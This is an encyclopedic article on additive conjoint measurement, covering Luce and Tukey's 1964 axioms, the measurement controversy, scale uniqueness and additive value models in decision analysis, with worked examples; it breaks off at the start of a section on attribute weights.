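# Additive conjoint measurement: Luce and Tukey's foundation for value models

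## Measuring attributes that cannot be physically added

Additive conjoint measurement is a mathematical theory of how to derive numbers from a ranking. The objects in the ranking vary on two or more attributes at once, as jobs vary in salary and commute, and the only data are judgements of which combination ranks higher. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the theory in 1964, in the first article of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. They gave conditions under which one can assign a number to each level of each attribute so that the sums reproduce the ranking. Decision analysts who score options by adding up points rely on conditions of this kind, and the market-research technique of conjoint analysis shares the name.

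The theory answered an old objection to measurement in psychology. For decades, several physicists and philosophers held that attributes such as discomfort could not be measured because they cannot be physically added, the way short rods are joined end to end and counted to measure a length.

### Counting copies of a unit

The length of a rod *b* can be measured by laying exact copies of a smaller rod *a* end to end beside it. If 21 copies fall short of *b* and 22 overshoot it, then *b* is between 21 and 22 times as long as *a*. If eight copies match the rod that serves as the unit, *b* is between 21/8 and 22/8 units long, or 2.625 to 2.75. A small enough *a* makes this range as narrow as desired. The series of one copy, two copies, three copies and so on is called a standard sequence, and the procedure is called extensive measurement.

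Measuring length by joining rods works only because rods meet certain conditions. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, list them in a form close to the axioms that the mathematician Otto Hölder published in 1901. Comparing rods side by side must yield a weak order: any two rods can be compared, the comparisons are transitive, and ties may occur. Joining must respect the order, so that two longer rods together exceed two shorter ones. The grouping of three rods must make no difference, and two rods together must exceed either alone. Finally, no rod may be infinitely longer than another, so enough copies of the shorter rod must exceed the longer one (the Archimedean axiom). All these conditions hold whenever lengths add. Hölder also needed a different sort of condition, which guarantees a supply of small rods. Whenever *x* is longer than *y*, some third rod must be short enough to fit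 into the difference. A sparse collection of ordinary rods can fail this condition even though their lengths add.

Write *a* ∘ *b* for two rods joined and ≿ for "at least as long as". From the conditions it follows that a function φ exists, giving each rod a positive number, with

$$a \succsim b \text{ if and only if } \varphi(a) \ge \varphi(b), \qquad \varphi(a \circ b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b).$$

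This is a representation theorem, which establishes that if the objects obey the axioms, there are numbers whose arithmetic matches the observations. A uniqueness theorem is also needed to establish how much choice remains in assigning the numbers. For length, any two such functions differ only by a positive multiplier, as metres differ from feet, provided that addition represents joining. If we recorded $e^{\varphi}$ instead of φ, joining rods would correspond to multiplying their numbers, and no information would be lost. Using addition is therefore a convenience, unlike the order of the rods and the results of joining them, which are facts about the rods.

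The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by this remaining freedom. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales, as well as nominal scales, which only label classes. Stevens later added the log-interval scale.

| Scale | Changes that leave it equally good | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any order-preserving change | which of two is greater | hardness of minerals |
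| Interval | $x \to \alpha x + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$ | ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | $x \to \alpha x$, with $\alpha > 0$ | ratios | length |
| Log-interval | $x \to \alpha x^{\beta}$, with $\alpha, \beta > 0$ | ratios of differences between logarithms | density, inferred only from an ordering by mass |

On an interval scale such as Celsius, we can say that the step from 20 to 30 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 15, because this is still true after we convert the temperatures to Fahrenheit. The ratio between two temperatures changes with the conversion, so we cannot say that 30 degrees is twice as hot as 15.

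### Campbell and the Ferguson Committee

The physicist Norman Campbell, in books of 1920 and 1928, treated the counting of joined copies as the only foundation of measurement. Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, set out his requirements. Experiment must first show that the objects fall into an order, with a proper relation of equality. The old scratch test for the hardness of minerals fails this requirement, since two minerals may be unable to scratch each other and yet differ in their power to scratch a third. There must also be a physical way of combining objects that behaves like addition. For example, the order of combining must not matter, and equals joined to equals must give equals. A quantity that meets both requirements can be measured fundamentally. Campbell called every other quantity, such as density, "derived", because it is computed from quantities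 measured earlier. He conceded in 1920 that there might be some other way of assigning numerals, but saw little point in discussing it until somebody proposed one.

Psychologists had been claiming to measure sensations since Gustav Fechner's work of 1860. Fechner found series of stimuli in which each was just noticeably stronger than the one before, and he counted the steps as units of sensation. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations do not stand in additive relations, so calling one ten times as intense as another has no meaning. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, criticizes Fechner for taking it as self-evident that *n* equal steps make a total *n* times as large as one step. This is true only if differences between sensations add, which can be tested. Suppose an observer judges the difference between *f* and *g* equal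 to that between *i* and *j*, and the difference between *g* and *h* equal to that between *j* and *k*. If the differences add, the observer must also judge the difference between *f* and *h* equal to that between *i* and *k*, but a real observer might not.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists, including Campbell, to report on the possibility of "quantitative estimates of sensory events". The Ferguson Committee, as it is usually known, used the sone scale of loudness as the test case in its final report in 1940. Stevens and a colleague had published the scale in 1938.

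The committee never agreed that psychological measurement is impossible, though popular accounts say it did. According to Stevens, the 19 members finished with the same views they had started with. One of them maintained that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to that of its stimulus was "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until somebody gave a meaning to adding sensations. Stevens was not neutral, since his own scale was in dispute, but a later history, *Fundamental Measurement, Sensation Differences, and the British Controversy on Psychological Measurement, 1910–1940*, also describes the controversy as ending in deadlock. Michell attributes the negative verdict only to the members who were not psychologists. Narens and Luce write that a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible, which may well be right, but a majority opinion is not a finding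 of the whole committee. The report itself was more guarded than its reputation suggests. In a passage that Reese quotes, it records that some members, "perhaps all", might change their minds if new facts came to light, though no experimental method then in general use could establish the kind of facts they wanted.

Stevens replied by loosening the definition of measurement to the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. For him, the interesting question was what type of scale the rules produce. He also pointed out that with three suitably built balances, one could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan, so even weight could be measured without physical addition. Michell argues that Stevens's definition lets a researcher skip the empirical question of whether the attribute has an additive structure. Narens and Luce make a related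 complaint about the method Stevens later championed, in which people assign numbers to their own sensations. They object that he called the results ratio scales without ever supplying the axioms that would show it.

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes agree with the critics of the 1940s that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but reject their inference that no sound measurement was possible there.

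### The question of 1964

Luce and Tukey kept Campbell's insistence that numbers rest on testable laws and gave up the physical joining. Suppose a person ranks combinations of temperature and humidity by discomfort. There is nothing to lay end to end and no discomfort meter, only the ranking. Let *a* and *b* be temperatures and *p* and *q* humidities, and read ≿ as "at least as uncomfortable as". Are there numbers φ for the temperatures and ψ for the humidities such that

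$$(a,p) \succsim (b,q) \text{ if and only if } \varphi(a) + \psi(p) \ge \varphi(b) + \psi(q)\,?$$

If we can assign a number φ to each temperature and another number to each humidity so that their sums reproduce the ranking of discomfort, we have an additive representation. From that single ranking, we have measured temperature's contribution, humidity's contribution, and their joint effect together, which is why the article is titled "Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement". The thermometer readings serve only as labels. Going from 20 to 25 degrees may add far less discomfort than going from 30 to 35, and φ has to reflect that difference. Trade-offs replace the unit rod used to measure length. Successive temperature changes that each match the same change in humidity are equal steps on the φ scale.

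Luce and Tukey's abstract says that the classical method of comparing combinations of a single kind of quantity, such as masses on the pans of a balance, leads to a ratio scale, while comparing pairs made up of two kinds of quantity leads to interval scales with a common unit. These interval scales can usually be converted into ratio scales in a natural way. The article is subtitled "A New Type of Fundamental Measurement". Narens and Luce give further examples, including the loudness of pairs of sounds, one to each ear, and an animal's preferences among amounts of food that arrive after various delays.

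The abstract also connects the theory with two-way tables, which were familiar to a statistician like Tukey. In one such table, the rows have the values 1, 2 and 4 and the columns have the values 1, 3 and 9. Each cell contains the product of its row and column values, followed by the base-10 logarithm of that product in brackets.

| | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 (0.000) | 3 (0.477) | 9 (0.954) |
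| **2** | 2 (0.301) | 6 (0.778) | 18 (1.255) |
| **4** | 4 (0.602) | 12 (1.079) | 36 (1.556) |

Moving from the top row to the middle row adds 1 in the left column, 3 in the centre and 9 on the right. Statisticians call this dependence of the row effect on the column an interaction. It would count against additivity in an analysis of variance, the standard test of whether row and column effects simply add. In logarithms, the same move adds 0.301 in every column, so the interaction disappears while the ranking of the nine cells stays the same.

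An analysis of variance takes the numbers in the cells as given. Conjoint measurement uses only their order and tests whether any order-preserving rescaling would make the effects add. No such rescaling exists if the top row has a higher value than the middle row in one column and a lower value in another, because additive effects require the same row order in every column and rescaling cannot change the order. Rescaling can also fail when the row order is the same in every column, and identifying these less obvious cases requires axioms.

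A small table also allows different sets of values to fit the same ranking. The ranking above fits row values of 0, 2 and 4 with column values of 0, 3 and 6. It still fits if the last row value changes from 4 to 4.2, so ranking nine cells cannot establish whether the two row steps are equal. To derive an interval scale from a ranking, Luce and Tukey needed attributes with many more than three levels, and assumptions about how closely those levels are spaced.

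Physicists tend to leave such relations as products. Mass is density times volume, and a balance can rank samples of various substances and volumes by mass. Narens and Luce point out that $\alpha(\text{density} \times \text{volume})^{\beta}$ fits that ranking as well as the plain product does, for any positive α and β. Density inferred from the ranking alone is therefore on a log-interval scale, although it looks like a ratio scale in textbooks. The exponent is set to 1 because people already measure volume by joining volumes and prefer the two measures to agree. Taking logarithms turns $\alpha x^{\beta}$ into $\log \alpha + \beta \log x$, the transformation allowed on an interval scale, so the multiplicative and additive forms of the theory are equivalent.

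### Debreu's earlier theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu proved a result of this kind before Luce and Tukey, who worked independently of him. His *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, circulated in July 1959 and published in 1960, obtained additive numbers from an ordering by a different method. It built on geometry that goes back to G. Thomsen, in which the two attributes are the axes of a plane and curves connect equally ranked combinations. An additive representation exists when one can stretch and squeeze the axes until all the curves become parallel straight lines.

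Debreu's assumptions are topological. The levels of each attribute must form a connected range, without gaps, and the ordering must be continuous, so that preference never jumps when the levels shift slightly. Luce and Tukey instead made algebraic assumptions, roughly that one can find levels which exactly offset one another and that no difference is infinitely larger than another. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) compares the two approaches, using the form the algebraic one had reached by 1971. The topological assumptions imply the algebraic ones, but not the reverse. For example, attributes that come in equal whole steps have gaps between their levels but can still satisfy the algebraic assumptions. Debreu's theorem had the advantage of also guaranteeing numbers that vary continuously with the levels. Wakker proved that this continuity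 follows anyway when the ordering is continuous on connected ranges and at least two attributes matter, and on that basis he judged the algebraic approach more general.

Wakker's second reason for preferring the algebraic conditions concerns what an experimenter can learn. No observation can refute continuity by itself. Combined with the other axioms, it may rule out observable patterns of preference, but usually nobody can tell exactly which ones. The algebraic conditions have the same problem, though he thinks it is somewhat less severe.

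Conjoint measurement soon proved closer to Campbell's kind of measurement than it had first seemed. In 1964, David Krantz showed that one can define an operation on the pairs that obeys the same laws as joining rods. Hölder's theorem of 1901 then yields the additive numbers, even though the experiment involves no physical joining.

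## The axioms and the scales they yield

Krantz's operation works only if the ranking obeys certain laws, which Luce and Tukey had stated as axioms. For jobs that differ in salary and commute, (*a*, *p*) is a job with salary *a* and commute *p*, ≿ means "at least as good as", and ~ means a tie. The numbers sought are now φ for salaries and ψ for commutes. Luce restated the axioms in 1965 in *A "Fundamental" Axiomatization of Multiplicative Power Relations Among Three Variables*, and Johnston's *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (1966) gives them in almost the same form.

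### The 1964 axioms

1. Weak order: ≿ ranks all the jobs transitively, with ties allowed.
2. Solvability: for any job (*a*, *p*) and any commute *q*, some salary *f* gives (*f*, *q*) ~ (*a*, *p*). Likewise, for any salary *b*, some commute *x* gives (*b*, *x*) ~ (*a*, *p*).
3. Double cancellation: if (*a*, *x*) ≿ (*f*, *q*) and (*f*, *p*) ≿ (*b*, *x*), then (*a*, *p*) ≿ (*b*, *q*).
4. Archimedean axiom: suppose a series of salaries $a_i$ and a series of commutes $p_i$ run on without end in both directions, and one step on either always offsets one step on the other. Then every job ranks between some $(a_j, p_j)$ and some $(a_k, p_k)$.

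The theory also requires a non-trivial ranking, meaning that not all jobs tie. If salary matters, solvability ensures that commute matters too, because some change in commute must offset a change in salary.

Even the first axiom can fail, as in Johnston's example of voters who each rank the same candidates. In a table with a row for each voter and a column for each candidate, we can compare cells within a row but not across rows, because the rankings don't show whether one voter likes a candidate more than another voter does.

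Three of the four axioms are necessary: any ranking with an additive representation obeys them. This is obvious for weak order, since numbers are themselves ordered. For double cancellation, write the two premises as sums:

$$\varphi(a)+\psi(x) \ge \varphi(f)+\psi(q), \qquad \varphi(f)+\psi(p) \ge \varphi(b)+\psi(x).$$

Adding the inequalities puts φ(*f*) and ψ(*x*) on both sides, where they cancel. This leaves φ(*a*) + ψ(*p*) ≥ φ(*b*) + ψ(*q*), the conclusion of the axiom. The Archimedean axiom is necessary because each step of the series changes the sum by the same non-zero amount, so the sums eventually pass any number in either direction.

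Solvability, by contrast, guarantees a rich enough supply of levels, and a ranking can be additive without it. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) gives an example in which the first attribute can take any real value and the second only rational values. The sum of the two values determines the rank, so the ranking is additive, but no level *x* of the second attribute makes (0, *x*) tie with (√2, 0), because √2 is irrational.

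Given solvability, double cancellation implies independence, the condition that the ranking of salaries does not depend on the commute. Suppose (*a*, *p*) ≿ (*b*, *p*), and let *q* be any other commute. By solvability, some salary *f* satisfies (*f*, *q*) ~ (*b*, *p*). Then (*a*, *p*) ≿ (*f*, *q*) and (*f*, *q*) ≿ (*b*, *p*). These are the premises of double cancellation with *p* in place of *x* and *q* in place of *p*, so (*a*, *q*) ≿ (*b*, *q*). A symmetric argument shows that the ranking of commutes does not depend on the salary.

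### Why independence is not enough

The converse fails, and a table of nine cells is enough to show it. The numbers are ranks, with 1 the lowest.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| ***b*** | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| ***c*** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. But (*b*, *x*) ranks higher than (*a*, *y*), and (*c*, *y*) ranks higher than (*b*, *z*). If the ranking were additive, we could add those two inequalities, cancel φ(*b*) and ψ(*y*), and conclude that (*c*, *x*) ranks higher than (*a*, *z*). In the table, however, (*c*, *x*) has rank 4 and (*a*, *z*) has rank 6, so no order-preserving rescaling of the cells can make the row and column effects add.

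The Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation restricted to ties, would not have caught this. It requires that if (*a*, *x*) ~ (*f*, *q*) and (*f*, *p*) ~ (*b*, *x*), then (*a*, *p*) ~ (*b*, *q*). In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot use a similar ranking of nine cells to illustrate that the condition does not apply when there are no ties. It becomes useful once an interviewer can look for ties on purpose.

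### Building the scales from tied jobs

Write salaries in thousands and commutes in minutes, and start from the job (40, 60). An interviewer asks what salary with a 60-minute commute would be exactly as good as 40 with a 45-minute commute. The answer is 43. The interviewer then puts the same question about a salary of 43 with 45 minutes, and goes on in this way. The answers are:

- (43, 60) ~ (40, 45)
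- (47, 60) ~ (43, 45)
- (52, 60) ~ (47, 45)
- (58, 60) ~ (52, 45)

Each rise in salary offsets the same change of commute, from 45 minutes to 60, so the rises are all equal in value. If φ(40) = 0, ψ(60) = 0 and the first rise is the unit, the salaries 40, 43, 47, 52 and 58 thousand score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They form a standard sequence, although the rises grow from 3 thousand to 6 thousand.

The first tie also gives ψ(45) = 1. For the other commutes, the interviewer uses the rise from 40 to 43 as the measuring rod, and finds that (43, 45) ~ (40, 32) and (43, 32) ~ (40, 20). Commutes of 60, 45, 32 and 20 minutes therefore score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding the scores fills the whole grid:

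| Salary | 60 min | 45 min | 32 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **43** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **47** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **52** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **58** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The job (47, 20) scores 5 and (58, 60) scores 4, so the first should be the better one, although nobody has compared them.

Six ties have produced twenty scores, some of which are open to challenge. For example, (47, 45) and (43, 32) both score 3, but the interviewer never asked about that pair. Their tie follows from the Thomsen condition but, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, not from transitivity, independence, the Archimedean axiom or a rich supply of levels. We know that (47, 60) ~ (40, 32), since both tie with (43, 45), and that (40, 45) ~ (43, 60), so the condition yields (47, 45) ~ (43, 32). If a person gave all six answers but preferred one of these two jobs to the other, no additive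 scales could represent their preferences.

A salary of 45 scores between 1 and 2, and placing it more exactly takes smaller steps. To halve the unit, the interviewer looks for a salary *s* and a commute *t* with (*s*, 60) ~ (40, *t*) and (*s*, *t*) ~ (43, 60). Both must then score one half. Repeated halving would fix every score to any precision, but the axioms also allow attributes with equal whole steps and no half-steps. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to show that such axioms do not guarantee a dense grid of standard sequences. Their main representation theorem assumes a key construction. Their counter-model has an additive representation and so must satisfy double cancellation, although they present it as violating that condition.

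### Why the scales exist, and how far they are unique

Krantz's proof avoids the question of half-steps by defining a way to join two jobs into a third. The construction, as Johnston sets it out, starts from a reference job, here (40, 60). It replaces the first job with an equally good one that has the reference commute, and the second with an equally good one that has the reference salary. The joined job takes its salary from the first replacement and its commute from the second. For example, joining (43, 45) to (40, 45) means replacing (43, 45) with (47, 60) and keeping (40, 45), which already has the reference salary. The result is (47, 45), whose score of 3 is the sum of the two jobs' scores, 2 and 1.

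Joining jobs resembles joining rods only if the order does not matter. Joining (47, 60) to (43, 60) gives (47, 45), and joining them the other way round gives (43, 32). The interviewer had not checked that these two jobs tie. The Thomsen condition requires that they do, so it is the law that joining is commutative. With solvability, it also ensures that the grouping does not matter when three jobs are joined. Solvability ensures that the replacements always exist and that every job has an opposite that brings it back to the reference job. In algebraic terms, the classes of tied jobs form an ordered group.

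The Archimedean axiom then lets Hölder's theorem assign a real number *F* to each job, with addition representing joining. Define φ(*a*) as the number for (*a*, 60) and ψ(*p*) as the number for (40, *p*). Joining (*a*, 60) to (40, *p*) gives (*a*, *p*), so

$$F(a,p) = \varphi(a) + \psi(p),$$

which is the additive representation.

The numbers are nearly unique. Any other pair of scales φ′ and ψ′ whose sums reproduce the same ranking must satisfy

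$$\varphi' = \alpha\varphi + \beta_1, \qquad \psi' = \alpha\psi + \beta_2, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The two scales are interval scales with a common unit, α, and each has its own zero. Adding 10 to every salary score changes no comparison, because both jobs gain 10. Doubling the salary scores alone would break the first tie, since (43, 60) would score 2 and (40, 45) would score 1. Wherever we put the zeros, the salary rise from 43 to 52 is worth exactly as much as the cut from 60 minutes to 32.

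Physical attributes can often also be measured by joining objects, and Luce asked whether this method agrees with conjoint measurement. For example, ranking moving objects by kinetic energy, ½*mv*², yields conjoint scales for mass and velocity, but mass can also be measured by joining masses and counting them. The two sets of axioms alone ensure only that both scales put masses in the same order. Luce added a law connecting them, which for kinetic energy implies that quadrupling an object's mass has the same effect as doubling its velocity. He proved that, under this law, the multiplicative form of the conjoint scale is a power of the ordinary scale obtained by joining.

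### When offsets run out

Full solvability is implausible for jobs. Suppose salary *c* is better than salary *a*. Solvability then requires some commute *x* that makes (*a*, *x*) as good as (*c*, 60), a still better commute *y* that makes (*a*, *y*) as good as (*c*, *x*), and so on without end. But commutes cannot be shorter than zero minutes. Johnston regarded this requirement of unbounded attributes as the major drawback of the 1964 system.

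In a 1971 treatise, Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky replaced full solvability with restricted solvability, which requires an exact offset only between limits. If, at a given commute, one salary makes a job better than a second job and another salary makes it worse, then some salary must make the two jobs equally good. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a firm that chooses investments by their profit and their effect on its public image. The firm might decide that no profit could make up for the damage of investing in the cocaine trade. Restricted solvability allows this preference, which full solvability rules out.

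The earlier proof of independence relied on a salary *f* that may not exist under the weaker assumption, so the 1971 system assumes independence separately. Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem for two attributes that matter, with restricted solvability holding on each. An additive representation then exists exactly when the ranking is an independent weak order that satisfies the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean axiom, which now requires every standard sequence with a level above it and a level below it to be finite. The scales are as unique as before. With three or more attributes that matter, the Thomsen condition is unnecessary.

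Restricted solvability still fails for the additive ranking with fractions on one attribute, so additivity does not require it either. Ghosh and colleagues quote Luce and Louis Narens, who wrote in 1983 that they had once considered weakening solvability a largely technical matter but had since learned that it changes the results.

### Differences that are infinitely large

Someone might choose the job with the higher salary and consider the commute only when salaries are equal. This is a lexical ordering, in which any gain on the first attribute outweighs every gain on the second. If salaries come in whole thousands, additive scales can represent this ordering by giving each thousand 100 points and scoring commutes from 0 to 99. If salary varies continuously, no additive scales exist. Let *g* be how much more a 20-minute commute is worth than a 60-minute one. Every rise in salary, however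 small, must be worth more than *g*. Since a rise of one thousand can be divided into *n* smaller rises for any *n*, its value would have to exceed *ng* for every *n*, and no real number is that large.

This ordering also breaks solvability, since no rise in salary exactly offsets a longer commute. It therefore contains no standard sequences, and the Archimedean axiom has nothing to apply to. That axiom fails by itself in a second example, where a minister chooses one health programme for the north of a country and one for the south. Each programme saves some lives and some money, with losses counted as negative. The minister ranks the pairs by total lives saved and uses total money saved only to break ties. Any difference in the north can be offset exactly in the south, and double cancellation holds. Northern programmes that save ten lives and 0, 1, 2, 3 or more pounds form a standard sequence,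 because each step matches one pound in the south. This sequence violates the Archimedean axiom because it is infinite, yet all its programmes rank below one that saves eleven lives and no money.

No experiment could show that the Archimedean axiom fails, because if a million steps have fallen short, a million more might be enough. A success confirms the axiom only for the levels tried. Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, traces the difficulty to the form of the axiom. First-order logic, whose sentences are finite and quantify only over the objects themselves, can express that two copies of a rod exceed another rod, or that three do, but not that *some* number of copies does. Narens also proved that, in all interesting cases, first-order axioms do not imply the Archimedean one, so testing them is no substitute for testing it.

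He then showed that without it, the representation uses non-standard numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitesimals (positive quantities smaller than every positive real number). In the minister's ranking, a life could count as 1 and a pound as an infinitesimal. Narens proved his theorems for joined objects rather than conjoint rankings, but under full solvability Krantz's construction turns a ranking of pairs into an ordered group, the kind of structure Narens worked with.

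Some philosophers hold that there are "higher values", any amount of which is better than any amount of some lower value. Many have thought this incompatible with additive measurement, but *Higher Values and Non-Archimedean Additivity* (2007) offers a fairly simple model in which the two are compatible, with values represented by sets of ordered pairs of real numbers instead of single numbers.

### Finite rankings

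A finite table seldom contains the exact ties that a standard sequence needs. Without solvability, the axioms so far are no longer sufficient for an additive representation, and longer cancellation conditions are needed. Take *m* comparisons in which the left-hand jobs, taken together, use the same salaries and the same commutes as the right-hand jobs, each the same number of times. In an additive representation, the two sides have equal totals, so if the left-hand job is at least as good in all the comparisons but one, it cannot be strictly better in the remaining one. Independence follows from this condition for *m* = 2, and double cancellation is a case of *m* = 3. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that a finite ranking in which all jobs are comparable has an additive representation exactly when the condition holds for every *m*.

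No fixed *m* is enough for all finite conjoint rankings, because for every *m* from 2 upwards, some finite ranking passes the condition for *m* and fails it for *m* + 1. Scott and Suppes had shown something similar for a closely related problem in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* in 1958. Suppose a listener compares differences in loudness among ten sounds. The four steps from the first sound to the fifth match, in a different order, the four steps from the sixth to the tenth, yet the listener judges the first stretch as a whole to be smaller than the second. No numbers can fit these judgments, but if any one sound is removed, numbers fit the remaining nine. Scott and Suppes built such a case for every even number of items from ten upwards, so a test that examines a fixed number of items at a time will always miss some failures. For a conjoint table of a given size, a finite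 list of conditions is enough, though working out how long it must be is a hard problem in combinatorics.

In practice, the list is unnecessary, because linear programming, a standard method for systems of equations and inequalities, can show whether a solution exists. The score of each level is an unknown, each preference is an inequality between sums, and each tie is an equation. The table of nine ranks has six unknowns, and three of its inequalities contradict one another, so no solution exists.

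A small table can have quite different solutions. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of six combinations, the middle of three levels can lie one third or two thirds of the way from the worst to the best. Ties narrow the range of solutions. The six tied pairs of jobs fix all nine salary and commute scores once we choose the two zeros and the unit. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* investigates when finite data determine the scales in this way.

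## Additive value models in decision analysis

An analyst who scores options on several attributes and adds up the scores assumes that an additive representation exists. The totals form a value function, which gives each option a number so that the numbers reproduce a person's preferences among outcomes that are certain. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, trace decision analysis to work by Howard Raiffa and Ward Edwards that began in the 1960s. Ralph Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, then gave practitioners a condition for adding scores and procedures for finding the scores. Some of the resulting models are large, such as one in a US Air Force study published in 1998 that added up scores on 134 attributes to compare 43 concepts for air and space systems.

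### Three or more attributes

The textbook condition for an additive value model is mutual preferential independence, which means that preferences over any subset of the attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. If jobs differ in salary, commute and holiday, a person must trade salary against commute in the same way whether both jobs offer 25 days of holiday or 35.

A fixed ranking on each attribute is not enough for an additive value model. Suppose someone ranks options by *xy* + *z*, where all three numbers are positive. More of each is always better. But lowering *x* from 2 to 1 reduces the total by 1 when *y* = 1 and by 2 when *y* = 2. A rise of 1.5 in *z* makes up for the first loss but not the second, so the trade-off between *x* and *z* depends on *y*.

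Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem for rankings in which at least three attributes matter and restricted solvability holds on every attribute. Scales $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with

$$x \succsim y \text{ if and only if } v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n) \ge v_1(y_1) + \dots + v_n(y_n)$$

then exist exactly when the ranking is a weak order that satisfies mutual preferential independence and the Archimedean axiom. As with two attributes, they are interval scales with a common unit.

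Double cancellation is missing from this list because a third attribute makes it provable. With only salary and commute, the tie between (47, 45) and (43, 32) had to be assumed. Now let every job in that example come with 25 days of holiday, and suppose that 35 days would make up for a drop in salary from 47 to 40, so that (47, 60, 25) ~ (40, 60, 35). Then:

- This trade of salary against holiday holds at any commute, so (47, 45, 25) ~ (40, 45, 35).
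- The interviewer found that (40, 45) ~ (43, 60) with 25 days of holiday. The same tie holds with 35 days, so (40, 45, 35) ~ (43, 60, 35).
- (40, 32, 25) ties with (47, 60, 25) and therefore with (40, 60, 35). This trade of commute against holiday holds at any salary, so (43, 32, 25) ~ (43, 60, 35).

Linking the three ties gives (47, 45, 25) ~ (43, 32, 25). Each step uses independence for a different pair of attributes. A full proof must also cover cases where no available holiday is long enough for the first trade.

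### When preferences interact

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe independence as almost universally accepted in the field, but warn that it is easy to find cases where it is inadequate. In one of their examples, most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. No additive scales can represent this, because red would have to score both higher and lower than white. In another, someone who prefers pizza to steak may still want steak tomorrow after eating pizza today.

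Many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. They would score the quality of the dish, the quality of the wine and how well the two go together, or add variety as an attribute of the week's meals. In welfare economics, *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) applies the theorem with different people's interests as the "attributes". The same assumption then excludes anyone who wishes others small gains while they are poorer than he is and small losses once they are richer.

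The other remedy is a model with interactions. One of the best known is the Choquet integral, which for two attributes with scores $f_1$ and $f_2$ takes the form

$$m_1 f_1 + m_2 f_2 + m_{12}\min(f_1, f_2).$$

In the Choquet integral, a positive $m_{12}$ gives extra credit to options that do well on both attributes. This requires judging which score is lower, for example whether a car's colour is better or worse than its fuel consumption. Timonin (2018), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, points out that the additive model needs only comparable units, since each scale has its own arbitrary zero. His axioms derive the comparison of levels from preferences, but they do not allow red wine to be strictly better than white with one dish and strictly worse with another, so modelling a gourmet with such preferences still requires new attributes.

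### Finding the scales

Building standard sequences from tied options, as in the job example, follows the theory most closely, but according to Bouyssou and Pirlot, analysts seldom do it. The method needs attributes with finely spaced levels, and people must identify exact ties between imaginary options, which they find harder than judging preferences between real ones. An error in the first step also carries over into all the later ones.

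Even swaps, a method that Keeney and Raiffa developed with John Hammond, uses ties without building scales at all. In one example, a consultant is choosing an office and has narrowed the choice to three:

| | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute (minutes) | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Clients living nearby | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Services | phone and fax | none | all |
| Size (square feet) | 700 | 500 | 950 |
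| Monthly cost | $1,700 | $1,500 | $1,900 |

The consultant judges that having 78% of clients nearby instead of 70% would exactly offset an increase in the commute to *c* to 25 minutes. This swap makes all three commutes equal, so they can be ignored. To equalize services, the consultant judges that phone and fax at *c* would be worth another $250 a month, and that *d* with only phone and fax would have to cost $100 less. Now *b* is better than *c* on every remaining attribute. Finally, the consultant would pay $250 more for *b* if it were as large as *d*. That puts *b* at $1,950 with 80% of clients nearby, against $1,800 and 85% for *d*, so the consultant chooses *d*.

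Dropping an attribute on which the options are equal is valid only if preferences over the other attributes do not depend on its level, so even this informal method relies on preferential independence. It works well for a handful of options, but if another office comes on the market, the decision maker has to go through the questions again.

A third approach starts from overall judgements and works back to the scales. In UTA, which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published in 1982, the person ranks some options they know well. The analyst approximates each scale with connected straight segments, so the only unknowns are the values where the segments meet. Linear programming then finds the values that reproduce the ranking with the smallest total error. If the error is zero, infinitely many other solutions usually fit equally well, and the one the program returns depends on an arbitrary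 choice of what to minimise. A perfect fit to a few comparisons is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the scales. If some error remains, the segments may be too coarse, the person may have answered carelessly, or their preferences may not be additive.

Exact ties give much more information than rankings. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) ask two people the same questions and receive both answers without knowing who gave which. One question is what price would make a car with a range of 400 km exactly as good as one with a range of 200 km at €30,000, and the answers are €34,000 and €43,000. They prove that finitely many such questions are enough to recover both value functions, assuming error-free answers and scales made of straight segments with known breakpoints. Questions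 within one segment of each scale reveal the two slopes, and questions that cross into a neighbouring segment show which slopes belong to the same person.

### What weights mean

Analysts usually rescale each attribute to run from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and then multiply by weights that sum to 1:

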